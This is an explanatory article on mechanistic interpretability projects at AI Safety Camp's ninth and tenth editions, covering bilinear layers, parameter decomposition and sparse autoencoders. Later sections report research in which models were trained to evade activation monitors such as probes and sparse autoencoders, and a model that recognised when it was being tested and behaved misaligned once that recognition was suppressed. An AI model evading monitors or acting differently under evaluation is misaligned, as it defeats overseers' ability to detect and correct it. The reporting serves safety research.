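# Mechanistic interpretability projects at AI Safety Camp's ninth and tenth editions

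## What the calls asked for and which projects they produced

AI Safety Camp (AISC) is an online programme in which volunteer teams spend about three months on a research project meant to make future AI systems safer. A research lead, someone with research experience, proposes the project, picks the team and guides the work. The ninth edition (AISC9) ran from January to April 2024 and the tenth (AISC10) from January to April 2025. Eleven projects from these editions belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a neural network computes by studying its weights and internal activity. The weights are numbers set during training that stay fixed while people use the network.

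### The basic terms

Developers design the procedure that trains a network, but no programmer writes the method the trained network uses to solve a problem. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the field from other interpretability work by its focus on how a model solves a whole class of problems, whereas much of the older work examined why a model made one particular decision. By the paper's definition, people understand a network's decision-making when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it. A plausible story about one layer doesn't meet this demanding standard. Guessing from how a person would do the task is also risky. The same review describes a small network that learned modular addition (adding, then keeping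 only the remainder, as on a clock face) using a Fourier transform, which researchers recognised only afterwards.

Most of the camp projects concern transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. Take the unfinished sentence "The keys that the man holds", which a competent model should continue with "are" and not "is". The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP layer transforms each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that is already there. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer does this to a token's vector $x$:

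$$x' = x + \text{Attention}(x, \text{earlier tokens}), \qquad x'' = x' + \text{MLP}(x')$$

The residual stream is the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and "are" should score higher than "is". An activation is any number the network computes in the process.

To get the verb right, the model has to represent that the subject is plural, even though the nearest noun, "man", is singular. A feature is a property of the input that a model represents internally. Researchers often treat a feature as a direction in activation space. If $d$ is a unit vector in the "plural subject" direction and $x$ is the model's activation vector, the dot product $x \cdot d$ measures how strongly the feature is present.

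A layer with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, and text has far more properties than that. Models can store the extra features in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. For example, three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so switching on one feature at strength 1 produces a false reading of −0.5 on each of the other two. This interference does little harm to the model if the features rarely occur together. Superposition is a bigger problem for researchers, because one unit of the network may then respond to several unrelated things.

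Suppose one component marks "keys" as plural, an attention head (one of several attention units in a layer) carries the mark to the last token, and a later MLP layer uses it to raise the score of "are". Together they form a circuit. Researchers usually test a circuit by ablation, which means removing or replacing part of the model's activity to see what depends on it. They might replace the head's output with its average over many other sentences and run the model again. If "are" no longer scores higher than "is", the behaviour depended on the head. Otherwise, the head may be irrelevant, or another component may do the same job, so a single ablation is seldom conclusive. This circuit is invented, but one AISC10 team did study verb agreement across a relative clause.

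Sharkey and colleagues divide the field's methods into two approaches. Reverse engineering means breaking a network into parts, proposing a role for each and testing the proposal. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned features, are used for the first step. In concept-based work, researchers start from a concept, such as deception, and look for the parts of the network that correspond to it. They often use a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations.

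### From a proposal to a team

Both editions began with a call for research leads. Applicants needed some research experience; a year of a PhD or an earlier AI safety programme was enough. They could propose someone else's idea if they understood it and cited its source. The organisers, Linda Linsefors and Remmelt Ellen, commented on each proposal and guaranteed at least one conversation to everyone who applied on time. They then judged only the revised version.

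AI Safety Camp listed four criteria for AISC9. The theory of impact had to explain how success would make the world safer. The plan had to suit a remote team with three months. The lead had to have the skills, commitment and time to complete the project. The remaining criterion was downside risk, mainly the risk of speeding up AI capabilities, and the organisers would reject a project that they expected to "enhance capabilities more than safety". AI Safety Camp kept these criteria for AISC10 but renamed "theory of impact" to "theory of change". The organisers advertised accepted projects, and each project's lead interviewed applicants and chose the team.

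The terms below come from the two calls. The publication dates come from the *AI Safety Camp* index of posts on LessWrong, the forum where the organisers announce each edition.

| | AISC9 | AISC10 |
|---|---|---|
| Call for leads published | 13 September 2023 | 23 August 2024 |
| Leads apply by | 6 October (late applications 11 October) | 22 September |
| Revised proposals due | 3 November | 20 October |
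| Accepted projects go online | 10 November | 25 October |
| Team applications close | 1 December | 17 November |
| Research period | 15 January to 28 April 2024 | 13 January to 25 April 2025 |
| Minimum hours a week | 5 for everyone | 10 for leads |
| Stipend for the whole camp | About $1,000 per member, $1,500 per lead | $1,500 per lead; members' stipends uncertain |

AISC9's minimum commitment was five hours a week. At that rate, one person would contribute about 75 hours over fifteen weeks, and a five-person team would contribute 375, or roughly nine weeks of full-time work by one researcher. For AISC10, an organiser told applicants in a comment below the camp's announcement that joining a team meant committing to ten or more hours a week.

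Money was also short. The AISC9 call listed $99,000 for stipends and told leads that the camp could not pay for software subscriptions or cloud computing. The organisers were working unpaid because they had frozen salary money that came from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. Teams without their own money for computing had good reason to choose small models, and many projects used them, though their leads also had scientific reasons.

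When AISC9 closed, AI Safety Camp reported that the edition had 159 participants and two staff, the most participants and the fewest staff of any edition up to then. It had raised just enough to pay the two organisers for one more round. Linsefors wrote in a comment on the post that the money had already arrived from Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects. By the call for the 2026 edition, AI Safety Camp had no money for stipends.

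The AISC9 proposal *Out-of-context learning interpretability* (Levoso Fernández, 2023) shows what the criteria meant for an interpretability project. The aim was to study how a model applies facts from training in a new context. The team would train a toy model on statements of the form A → B and B → C, then check whether it inferred A → C, which it had never seen. If it did, they would look for the circuit responsible by inspecting which tokens attend to which, reading intermediate vectors as if they were final predictions (the "logit lens"), and copying activations from one run into another to see what changes ("activation patching").

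Levoso thought toy models would probably not show the effect, since the earlier papers had fine-tuned existing language models (trained them further). The first fallback was therefore to fine-tune one. If the team still had no working model after a few weeks, it would switch to a project on algorithm distillation, for which Levoso had already trained a model. Setting up the code and training one model would not give five people enough to do, so the spare members could start on the distillation project in the meantime.

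Levoso was unusually frank about downside risk, writing in the proposal that knowing how models work and making them more capable are "intrinsically linked", so useful results might also advance capabilities. Levoso thought the trade-off was often favourable for interpretability and was prepared to withhold a result if necessary. The organisers accepted the project, so they evidently did not treat some risk of advancing capabilities as disqualifying. They had to weigh that risk against the benefits, though nobody can measure the balance in advance.

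### How interpretability entered the programme

Neither call for leads had a category for mechanistic interpretability. AISC9 had one area for work to restrict companies' scaling of AI, on the premise that people could not control artificial general intelligence well enough to keep it safe, and another for "everything else". Ellen reviewed proposals in the first area and Linsefors reviewed the rest, so interpretability proposals went to Linsefors. For AISC10, the organisers welcomed "many types of projects" and pointed to ideas on only two subjects: stopping harmful AI and interpretability, the latter through a link to "some mech-interp ideas".

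The heading "Mech-Interp" appeared when AI Safety Camp announced the accepted projects. It covered six of the 29 projects for AISC9 and four of the 32 for AISC10. The category's boundary was loose, and the organisers put Jett Janiak's AISC9 project, TinyEvals, under "Evaluating and Steering Models" although it was close in subject. Janiak planned to catalogue what very small story-writing models can do so that others could look for the circuits behind those abilities.

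The organisers showed little sign of seeking interpretability projects in 2023. Two weeks after the AISC9 call, Linsefors published a wish list of projects, none of which involved interpretability. The ideas included testing whether natural selection would push any autonomous system towards copying itself, joint investigations by people who disagree, limits on AI capabilities, and a map of the different end goals that people in AI safety have in mind. Linsefors presented these as worthwhile but said the list was not a careful ranking, so the omission is weak evidence about the organisers' priorities.

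In a later version of the proposal template, by contrast, AI Safety Camp gave applicants four accepted AISC9 projects as examples to follow. Two came from the "Mech-Interp" group (the projects on language-model trajectories and on ambitious mechanistic interpretability), a third was TinyEvals, and the fourth was a legal campaign over the use of copyrighted data. In the same template, the camp also asked for a first step, a backup plan, the most and least ambitious versions of the project, and a team of three to five.

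Would-be leads could also find project ideas elsewhere. *A List of 45+ Mech Interp Project Ideas* (Sharkey, 2024), published about five weeks before the AISC10 call, gave suggestions from the interpretability team at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The team had more ideas than it could pursue and considered the best-known earlier list, 200 problems collected by the researcher Neel Nanda, out of date after a year and a half. Apollo's headings included understanding features and designing models that are easier to interpret. Both subjects also appeared among the AISC10 proposals, though the leads did not necessarily take them from Apollo, since one of the two continued work from AISC9.

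Levoso reported in *Creating a Discord server for Mechanistic Interpretability Projects* that 46 applicants to an earlier edition listed a project on search in transformers as their first choice, more than for any other project. Levoso did not give the total number of applicants, so the figure doesn't show what share of all applicants wanted interpretability. A team of the usual size would not have had room for most of the 46. Levoso also relayed Linsefors's view that a shortage of proposals was one of the main bottlenecks, and set up the Discord server so that people could organise projects without the camp.

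The organisers advertised 29 projects for AISC9, up from 14 accepted in the previous round. They included a new round of the search project and a project led by Levoso. After AISC9, Linsefors said the bottleneck was now the staff time needed to comment on every proposal.

### The eleven projects

For AISC9, the table uses the summaries of the plans that Pochinkov (2023) wrote for applicants in *AISC 2024*. Pochinkov led one of the projects and wrote most of the summaries without the other leads' review. For AISC10, the table draws on the announcement and on the results that AI Safety Camp published in September 2025.

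| Edition | Project | Lead | Question | Model studied or planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISC9 | Modelling trajectories of language models | Nicky Pochinkov | Do a model's activations reveal the themes of the text it will go on to write, beyond the next token? | Language models |
| AISC9 | Towards ambitious mechanistic interpretability | Alice Rigg | How can researchers improve, automate and measure explanations of features? | Transformers |
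| AISC9 | Exploring toy models of agents | Paul Colognese, Arun Jose | Can probes find the objective that an agent is pursuing? | Toy agents, extending work on a maze-solving network |
| AISC9 | High-level mechanistic interpretability and activation engineering library | Jamie Coombes | Can one software library replace the code that researchers keep rewriting? | None; tools for large neural networks |
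| AISC9 | Out-of-context learning interpretability | Víctor Levoso Fernández | How does a model apply facts from training in a new context? | A toy model, or a fine-tuned language model |
| AISC9 | Understanding search and goal representations in transformers | Michael Ivanitskiy, with Tilman Räuker and Alex Spies | Do transformers search internally, and do they represent goals? | Toy transformers that solve mazes |
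| AISC10 | Understanding the reasoning capabilities of LLMs | Sonakshi Chauhan | Do language models reason, or only match patterns? | GPT-2, DeepSeek and Gemma |
| AISC10 | Mechanistic interpretability via learning differential equations | Valentin Slepukhin | How does a transformer predict a series of numbers or infer the equation behind it? | Transformers for numerical time series |
| AISC10 | Towards understanding features | Kola Ayonrinde | What are features, and how should researchers extract them? | Language models and synthetic data |
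| AISC10 | Towards ambitious mechanistic interpretability II | Alice Rigg | As announced: how do bilinear models work? As carried out: what do sparse autoencoders miss, and when do models plan ahead? | Gemma-2 |
| AISC10 | Detecting deception with linear probes | Shivam Raval | Can a probe tell when a language model is being deceptive? | Large language models |

"Ambitious" in the titles of Rigg's two projects refers to ambitious mechanistic interpretability, whose goal is "to fully understand how neural networks work", according to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. The essay defended that goal when some researchers had turned to more pragmatic methods. Rigg argued that the field must succeed at this scale to be a plausible safety strategy.

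The deception project was not in the AISC10 announcement, which has only four entries under "Mech-Interp", but it appears in the published results. There the team explains that they started from AI control, the study of safeguards meant to hold even if a model works against them. Control experiments need a lot of infrastructure, so the team turned to probes as a way to get started. Raval is also listed as a member of Ayonrinde's team; the camp let people officially join only one team but allowed them to help others. The research directory *Lie and deception detectors* lists *Caught in the Act*, a paper by the same four people.

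Other projects also departed from their plans. Rigg's first team planned to improve automated explanations of features but ended up working on bilinear layers, which are MLP layers that multiply two linear maps of their input and have no other nonlinearity. Her second proposal was to study those layers in depth, but the team reported two pieces of work on other subjects. The camp's rules allowed this because the lead's job included choosing a new direction when a plan failed. Team sizes also differed from the template. Slepukhin's team had 23 members, Ayonrinde's had ten, and Chauhan's and Raval's had four each.

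The review by Sharkey and colleagues, which collects the views of 29 researchers, gives a rough measure of how much of the field these projects covered. The first version came out in January 2025, as the AISC10 teams were starting work, so it cannot have shaped the proposals. Sharkey and colleagues published the review in a journal that September. It sorts open problems into methods, applications and the field's place in society, and the camp projects fall mostly under methods. Ayonrinde's project and Rigg's work on sparse autoencoders address how to break a network into parts, and the work on bilinear layers fits the review's section on building models that are easier to break into parts. Pochinkov's project is closer to the application of predicting what a model will do, and Raval's is closer to monitoring models for unsafe thinking. None of the eleven projects took up the review's questions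 about policy.

Validation, the step in which researchers check whether their description of a component is true, got the least coverage. Jake Ward, a member of Ayonrinde's team, worked on it directly. Ward used synthetic data with known features to find out when sparse autoencoders recover those features, and devised statistical tests that could be applied to real data.

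## Reading a model's computation from its weights

In her AISC9 proposal, Alice Rigg wrote that interpretability would be a plausible safety agenda only if it succeeded on an ambitious scale. The aims listed in *AISC 2024* were all about explaining models better, but her team ended up changing the model.

In her proposal for AISC10, Rigg wrote that the first team had "revived the interpretable architectures agenda" by showing that bilinear layers are substantially easier to interpret than the usual kind. She thought this was one of the field's most important results and that it opened "a plausible path to success". She answered "Maybe" to the question of whether interpretable architectures would be enough to make the full ambition achievable.

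### Why ordinary weights are hard to read

Anyone with a model's weights can inspect each one, but it is hard to work out what they do together. An ordinary MLP layer multiplies a token's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. A common choice of function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix, and the layer could compute only weighted sums.

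With ReLU, the effect of one input depends on the others. Take a unit that computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. Raising $x_1$ from 0 to 1 does nothing if $x_2$ is 0, but adds 1 to the output if $x_2$ is 1. The weight on $x_1$ is the same in both cases, so the weight alone doesn't show how much $x_1$ matters. A real layer has hundreds or thousands of inputs, which can also interact in groups of three or more. ReLU also acts on each unit separately, so researchers can't simply rewrite the layer in terms of features that are spread over many units.

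Most researchers therefore run a model on a large body of text and look for features in its activations, the numbers it computes internally. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) objected that features found this way depend on the chosen text and may mislead on unfamiliar inputs. They wanted to connect the features to the weights that compute them.

### The bilinear method

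Many current language models use a gated MLP layer, which computes

$$g(x) = (Wx) \odot \sigma(Vx)$$

where $W$ and $V$ are weight matrices, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. A third matrix then maps $g(x)$ back to the residual stream. A bilinear layer leaves out $\sigma$:

$$g(x) = (Wx) \odot (Vx)$$

Each entry of $g(x)$ is a product of two weighted sums of the inputs, so the inputs interact only in pairs. Lee Sharkey suggested in a 2023 technical note that this form would suit interpretability.

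Suppose a researcher wants to know what pushes the output in a direction $u$, such as the direction that raises an image classifier's score for the digit 3. If $w_a$ and $v_a$ are row $a$ of $W$ and $V$, the output along $u$ is

$$u^\top g(x) = \sum_a u_a (w_a^\top x)(v_a^\top x) = x^\top Q x, \qquad Q = \sum_a u_a\, w_a v_a^\top$$

The entry $Q_{ij}$ is the weight on the product $x_i x_j$. Since $x_i x_j$ equals $x_j x_i$, only the total $Q_{ij} + Q_{ji}$ affects the output, and the researcher can replace $Q$ with the symmetric matrix $\tfrac{1}{2}(Q + Q^\top)$ without changing any result. A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and a full set of unit eigenvectors $e_i$ at right angles to one another. Written in terms of them, the output is a weighted sum of squares:

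$$x^\top Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i (e_i^\top x)^2$$

Each term depends on a single direction in the input, and there are no longer any interactions between directions. The size of an eigenvalue indicates how much its term can matter, so a researcher can start with the terms for the largest few.

The smallest example is a layer that multiplies two inputs. The symmetric $Q$ has 0 on its diagonal and ½ in the other two places. Its eigenvectors are $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, with eigenvalues ½ and −½, which gives

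$$x_1 x_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 + x_2)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 - x_2)^2$$

For the input (3, 1), the terms are 4 and −1, and the output is their sum, 3. For (3, 0), the terms are 2.25 and −2.25, so the output is 0. The layer responds only when both inputs are nonzero, and this behaviour appears in the weights as the pair of opposite eigenvalues.

### What the weights showed

The 2024 workshop paper applied the method to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using classifiers with one or two bilinear layers. In a single-layer model with 300 dimensions, Pearce and colleagues could keep only ten eigenvectors per digit and lose less than 1% in accuracy. Many of the top eigenvectors looked like a digit or part of one. Models of the same size trained from different random starting weights had similar eigenvectors, with a cosine similarity of around 0.9 for about the first five.

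Looking at a single eigenvector could still be misleading. The three images that most strongly activated the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. The top negative eigenvector responded to a horizontal line across the middle, which a 4 has and a 1 lacks, so it probably cancelled the positive eigenvector's response to 4s.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) extended the work in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-based Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 ICLR paper co-authored by Sharkey. One of its tasks, adapted from a public challenge, had a known answer. The classifier had to output "true" if an image resembled one particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. Earlier solvers had used several methods, knowledge of the dataset and a hint. For a bilinear version of the classifier, an analysis of the weights alone found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector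 reproduced the target picture. This is good evidence that the method can recover a real algorithm, though the task suited the method because a squared term treats a pattern and its negative alike, as the classifier had to.

The team also used the weights to predict failures. Classifiers trained without added noise had eigenvectors with large values at the edge of the image, where digits rarely reach. The researchers used these eigenvectors to design a pattern by hand, without running the model. Adding the pattern to the edge pixels made the model misread images.

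Language was harder, and the workshop paper had only preliminary results from a one-layer transformer trained on simple children's stories. For the output "swim", one eigenvector responded to aquatic animals as subjects, and a negative one responded to water that people don't swim in, such as rain and puddles. The top positive eigenvector responded both to the phrase "love to" and to contexts about putting on clothes, the latter presumably because "swim" also begins "swimsuit".

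For the conference paper, Pearce and colleagues trained a six-layer model with 33 million parameters on the same kind of stories. They used sparse autoencoders to find features going into and out of a layer, then read the connections between those features from the weights. One output feature raises the score of words like "good" when the context points to a bad word and the current token is a negation such as "not". Its matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. The pattern is close to that of the multiplication example. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel, but with a negation they no longer do. An approximation using those two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's true activation, or 0.76 on inputs where the feature was active. The researchers said they had cherry-picked the circuit.

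A broader test covered this model and two others, with 162 million and 335 million parameters. For most output features, two eigenvectors were enough for a correlation above 0.75, again counting only inputs on which the feature was active. But the result depended heavily on the sparse autoencoder. Training one 16 times as long raised the average correlation in the largest model from 0.17 to 0.59, while the share of the model's performance that the autoencoder preserved rose only from 0.60 to 0.66. How simple the computation looks therefore depends partly on which directions researchers choose to study, and in deep models they still find those directions from data.

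### The price of a readable layer

A more readable architecture is not very useful if it makes models much worse. Pearce and colleagues compared bilinear layers with two gated alternatives, ReGLU and SwiGLU, in six-layer models trained on the stories. SwiGLU is common in open models. The table gives the final loss (lower is better).

| Training budget | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
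| Same number of passes through the data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU needed 6% fewer passes to reach the bilinear model's loss, but each pass took longer. SwiGLU could train faster than the bilinear model if engineers optimised its code further.

Developers might also convert an existing model. In SwiGLU, $\sigma(z) = z \cdot \text{sigmoid}(\beta z)$. At $\beta = 0$ the sigmoid is always ½ and the function becomes linear, so lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0 turns the layer into a bilinear one. The workshop team did this to TinyLlama-1.1B, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens. After 105 million further tokens, the bilinear version had a validation loss of 2.450, against 2.294 for an ordinary TinyLlama given the same extra training. After 500 million tokens, the bilinear loss had fallen to 2.354. Lowering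 $\beta$ gradually worked no better than setting it to 0 at once. In a separate run for the conference paper, with 400 million tokens for both versions, the gap in loss was about 0.05.

The conversion took little compute and increased the loss only slightly. But Pearce and colleagues warned that it may change the model's knowledge and circuits in unpredictable ways. An explanation of the converted model might then be wrong about the original, so they recommended both studying and using the bilinear version. The two papers report how well the converted TinyLlama predicts text and do not analyse its weights.

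Depth is the more serious limit. To trace an output through two layers, a researcher splits it into eigenvectors of the second layer, then treats each of those as an output direction for the first. With $d$ dimensions and $n$ layers, one output leads to as many as $d^n$ eigenvectors. That is 90,000 for a two-layer model with 300 dimensions. For six layers with 512 dimensions it is about 18 quadrillion, not counting attention, which the method doesn't decompose. The conference paper avoided this growth by studying one layer at a time, but it had to rely on sparse autoencoders. Eigenvectors within a layer must also be at right angles to each other, while the model's own features need not be. One eigenvector may therefore combine several features, or one feature may be split across several eigenvectors.

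Rigg traces the work to AI Safety Camp, and both papers acknowledge the camp as the place where it began. The later paper also acknowledges MATS, a research training programme that supported Rigg and Michael Pearce during the project. MATS lists the paper by Pearce and colleagues among its fellows' publications.

### From bilinear layers to parameter decomposition

Rigg's AISC10 team turned to sparse autoencoders and planning, and others developed the bilinear idea further. Dooms and Gauderis (2025) used it to build a new kind of autoencoder that uses quadratic polynomials instead of directions. The polynomials can also describe curved structures, and researchers can analyze them algebraically without reference to particular inputs. Dooms and Gauderis called this an initial step. Other researchers have made attention bilinear too, so that almost the whole transformer consists of additions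 and multiplications, but such a model is still hard to interpret.

At Goodfire, an interpretability company, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) worked with an ordinary transformer and did not change its architecture. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* splits each of the transformer's weight matrices into a sum of simple matrices. Each simple matrix measures how much of one direction is present in its input and writes a proportional amount along another direction. A second network estimates how important each simple matrix is for the current token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training favours explanations that need few of these matrices, and it requires that removing the unimportant ones, wholly or partly and in any combination, preserve the model's output.

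The phrase "in any combination" matters because two pieces can cancel each other. Removing both then changes nothing, which might suggest that neither does anything, but removing only one changes the output. The Goodfire method searches for the removals that change the output most and trains the decomposition to withstand them.

Braun and colleagues tested the method on a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. The resulting decomposition had 9,972 pieces in use, and an average token needed 205 of them. Adding capacity did not increase the number of pieces in use, whereas comparable activation-based methods tend to split broad features into narrower ones as capacity grows. The pieces in attention layers often spanned several heads, so the method covers computations that the bilinear papers did not analyze. To test their understanding, the researchers also edited the weights by hand to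 change how the model predicts emoticons.

The explanation is far from complete. Keeping only the pieces with an importance above 0.1 raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.95, a level the original had reached after about 11% of its training. The decomposition held up fairly well against a 20-step search for damaging removals but failed badly against a 160-step search, though its developers doubt that complete robustness is desirable. Parameter decomposition works on ordinary models, whereas the exact decomposition of bilinear layers requires a particular architecture, but it is approximate and has to be trained on data.

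### Does safety need full understanding?

Remmelt Ellen, one of the camp's organisers, led an AISC10 project that used a model devised by Forrest Landry to try to prove that people could not control fully autonomous learning machinery well enough to keep it safe. If that is true, no interpretability method, including these two, can secure long-term safety. Researchers can read weights to learn what a system computes now, but a system that keeps learning also keeps changing its weights, and people would have to understand and correct each dangerous change in time.

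Nobody has yet proved the theorem, however. In results published by AI Safety Camp, the team called its work a "first, exploratory step" and was still asking whether the resources needed for control grow linearly, exponentially, or in sudden jumps as the system becomes more complex. The argument also concerns systems that already run autonomously, whereas interpretability could help people decide whether to give a system autonomy. Anyone who accepts Ellen's conclusion has a strong reason to want that check.

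A narrower critique grew out of High Actuation Spaces, another AISC9 project. In *Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities (MoSSAIC)*, Farr (2025) questioned mechanistic methods' assumptions that the structures researchers find will stay fairly stable as AI becomes more capable, and that those structures support reliable claims about safety. A "substrate" is roughly the architecture or environment in which a system runs. New tools attached to a model could unlock abilities that an earlier analysis missed. A new architecture might make existing methods useless, and an AI that redesigned itself could do this repeatedly.

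Farr's main evidence against the second assumption is an experiment by Luke Bailey and colleagues. They trained models to comply with harmful requests while evading linear probes, sparse autoencoders and other monitors of internal activity. When the researchers retrained the monitors, they could retrain the model to evade them again, as many as 70 times. This is a serious problem for anyone relying on a monitor, although the researchers deliberately trained the models to evade detection.

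It is weaker evidence against a complete account of the weights. A probe checks for one trace of a behaviour, and a model can produce the behaviour without leaving that trace. An exact decomposition of a bilinear layer includes everything the layer does, so training can't move the behaviour outside the decomposition, though it could make the decomposition too complicated to read. On the first assumption, Farr concedes that existing methods transferred well to Mamba, whose architecture is quite different from the transformer's. Farr also doesn't call interpretability worthless, but asks how far people can trust these methods when they argue that a system is safe to release. That is a reasonable question, and the results so far can't answer it for large models.

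By late 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, one of the largest in the field, had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team was disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, including its own, and now wanted to measure its methods on concrete tasks related to safety. The leading example came from Anthropic, whose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in the company's tests but often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, it showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. They had found the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

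The DeepMind team also saw some progress on models designed to be interpretable, but no sign that the techniques would become cheap enough for the most advanced systems. This objection only partly applies to bilinear layers, because the measured cost of training them is small, at least in models of up to about a billion parameters. Explaining a trained deep model is harder, and neither the camp's papers nor their successors have shown how to do it.

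Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argued for the opposite approach in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, speaking only for himself. He compared partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a proper debugger, which exposes false assumptions that nobody had thought to check. He also argued that researchers who know why a safety method works can better predict when it will stop working, which matters if future AI is very different from today's.

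Gao argued that ambitious work does get feedback, because researchers can replace parts of a model with their explanation and measure how much performance suffers. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest such measures, which Gao took as a sign that there is plenty of progress left to measure. There has already been some progress. A well-known 2022 study needed more than two dozen attention heads to explain one simple behaviour, and didn't attempt to explain the MLP layers. Gao's team explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen attention channels and neurons. Like Rigg's team, it did this by training new models that are easier to read. Gao suggested an interpretable version of GPT-1, a language model from 2018, as the next goal.

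One commenter replied that full understanding is unattainable, because an AI system learns more detail about the world than any person can hold in mind, and answering even one question confidently requires ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. A more modest goal, such as much more robust explanations, would be hard to distinguish from pragmatic interpretability. Another commenter objected to the pragmatic approach because developers who use a partial signal to improve a model also make the model more likely to evade that signal. A deeper explanation might be harder to evade and would show what had gone wrong.

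The second commenter's point is the best argument for continuing the ambitious work, and Bailey's experiment gives it some support, but it doesn't show that the work will succeed before people need it. Google DeepMind wanted research to pay off within about ten years and gave extra weight to the next two to five. It did not ask everyone to abandon reverse engineering, and the first commenter also wanted it to continue, so much of the dispute is about where an additional researcher would do the most good.

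## Finding features with sparse autoencoders and probes

Pearce and colleagues could interpret a single bilinear layer from its weights, but they needed sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find the features in deeper models. Two AISC10 teams examined how good SAE features are, and a third used linear probes.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers train an SAE on the activations of a larger model, whose own weights stay fixed. The encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a longer list of numbers, $z$, with one entry for each feature in the SAE's dictionary. The dictionary is usually several times as long as $h$, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). The decoder has a direction $d_i$ for each feature and rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

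$$\hat h = \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to make the following quantity small, on average, over a large number of activations:

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises active features, so most entries of $z$ are zero for any given token. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the largest few entries. Researchers don't specify the features beforehand; they name each one afterwards by reading the passages that activate it.

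The SAE error is the difference between an activation and its reconstruction, $\varepsilon = h - \hat h$. Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the SAE reconstructs it as (3, 3). The error is (0, 1), and its squared length is only 1/25 of the activation's. But if a later layer's output depends on whether the second number is above 3.5, this small error changes that output. Real SAE errors tend to change a model's predictions more than random errors of the same length do.

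The sparsity penalty can also favour the wrong features. Suppose a model has one feature along (1, 0) and another along (0, 1), and the two nearly always occur together at strength 1. If the true features are used to describe the activation (1, 1), the penalty is 2λ. A single invented feature along the diagonal reconstructs the activation just as well, with a penalty of only about 1.41λ.

Early tests on artificial data gave mixed results. Researchers at Conjecture, an AI company, found that a very simple autoencoder with this penalty recovered the true features behind a toy dataset. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* reported that when a model's features came in combinations, SAEs learned the combinations instead of the true features, whatever the learning rate or penalty. They mostly still did so when 75% of the training inputs showed a true feature on its own.

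### Ayonrinde's diagnosis

By May 2024, Anthropic (2024) had scaled SAEs up from a one-layer transformer to one of its commercial models. People were excited about the method but had made little practical use of it. In the project summary for AISC10, Kola Ayonrinde credited only one paper with a real application, *Sparse Feature Circuits* by Samuel Marks and colleagues, and noted that many of its circuits relied heavily on the error term. Ayonrinde thought this was because SAEs "simply aren't yet good enough at extracting features". The team hoped to improve them by combining newer SAE designs with older methods.

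This assumes that a model has true features and that extracting them better would make SAEs useful. The second assumption could be false even if the first is true.

Jake Ward used synthetic data to test how well SAEs extract features. In a test of this kind, a researcher chooses the feature directions, adds a few of them together to make each artificial activation, trains an SAE on the results and compares its directions with the chosen ones. This comparison isn't possible with a real model, because its true feature directions aren't known. AI Safety Camp's summary describes the project's aims but gives no findings, so it doesn't show how often SAEs succeed.

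Others have since built a much larger version of the test. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates data in which some features are correlated, some are far more common than others, and some form hierarchies, as with poodles, dogs and animals. One of its models has 16,384 known features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) explains the two main scores. One pairs the SAE's directions with the true ones and averages the cosine of the angle between them, ignoring sign, so a perfect match scores 1. The other measures whether matched features switch on for the same inputs. An SAE that fails on data built from linear features is unlikely to do better on a language model, but passing doesn't show that a language model's features are linear.

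Jacob Drori used crosscoders to study how features emerge during training. A crosscoder, which Anthropic (2024) introduced in a preliminary note, is an SAE that reads from and writes to several layers at once. The layers share one list of features, but each has its own encoder and decoder, so a researcher can follow the same feature from layer to layer. The method also works across models, including snapshots of one model at different points in its training. The camp's summary gives no results for Drori either. Another team studied the same question in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* and found that most features begin to form around a specific point in training, with more complex ones appearing later.

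A third member, Adam Lowet, used a standard scheme for labelling grammar to study how models represent relations between words, such as which noun is the subject of a verb.

### What is in the error?

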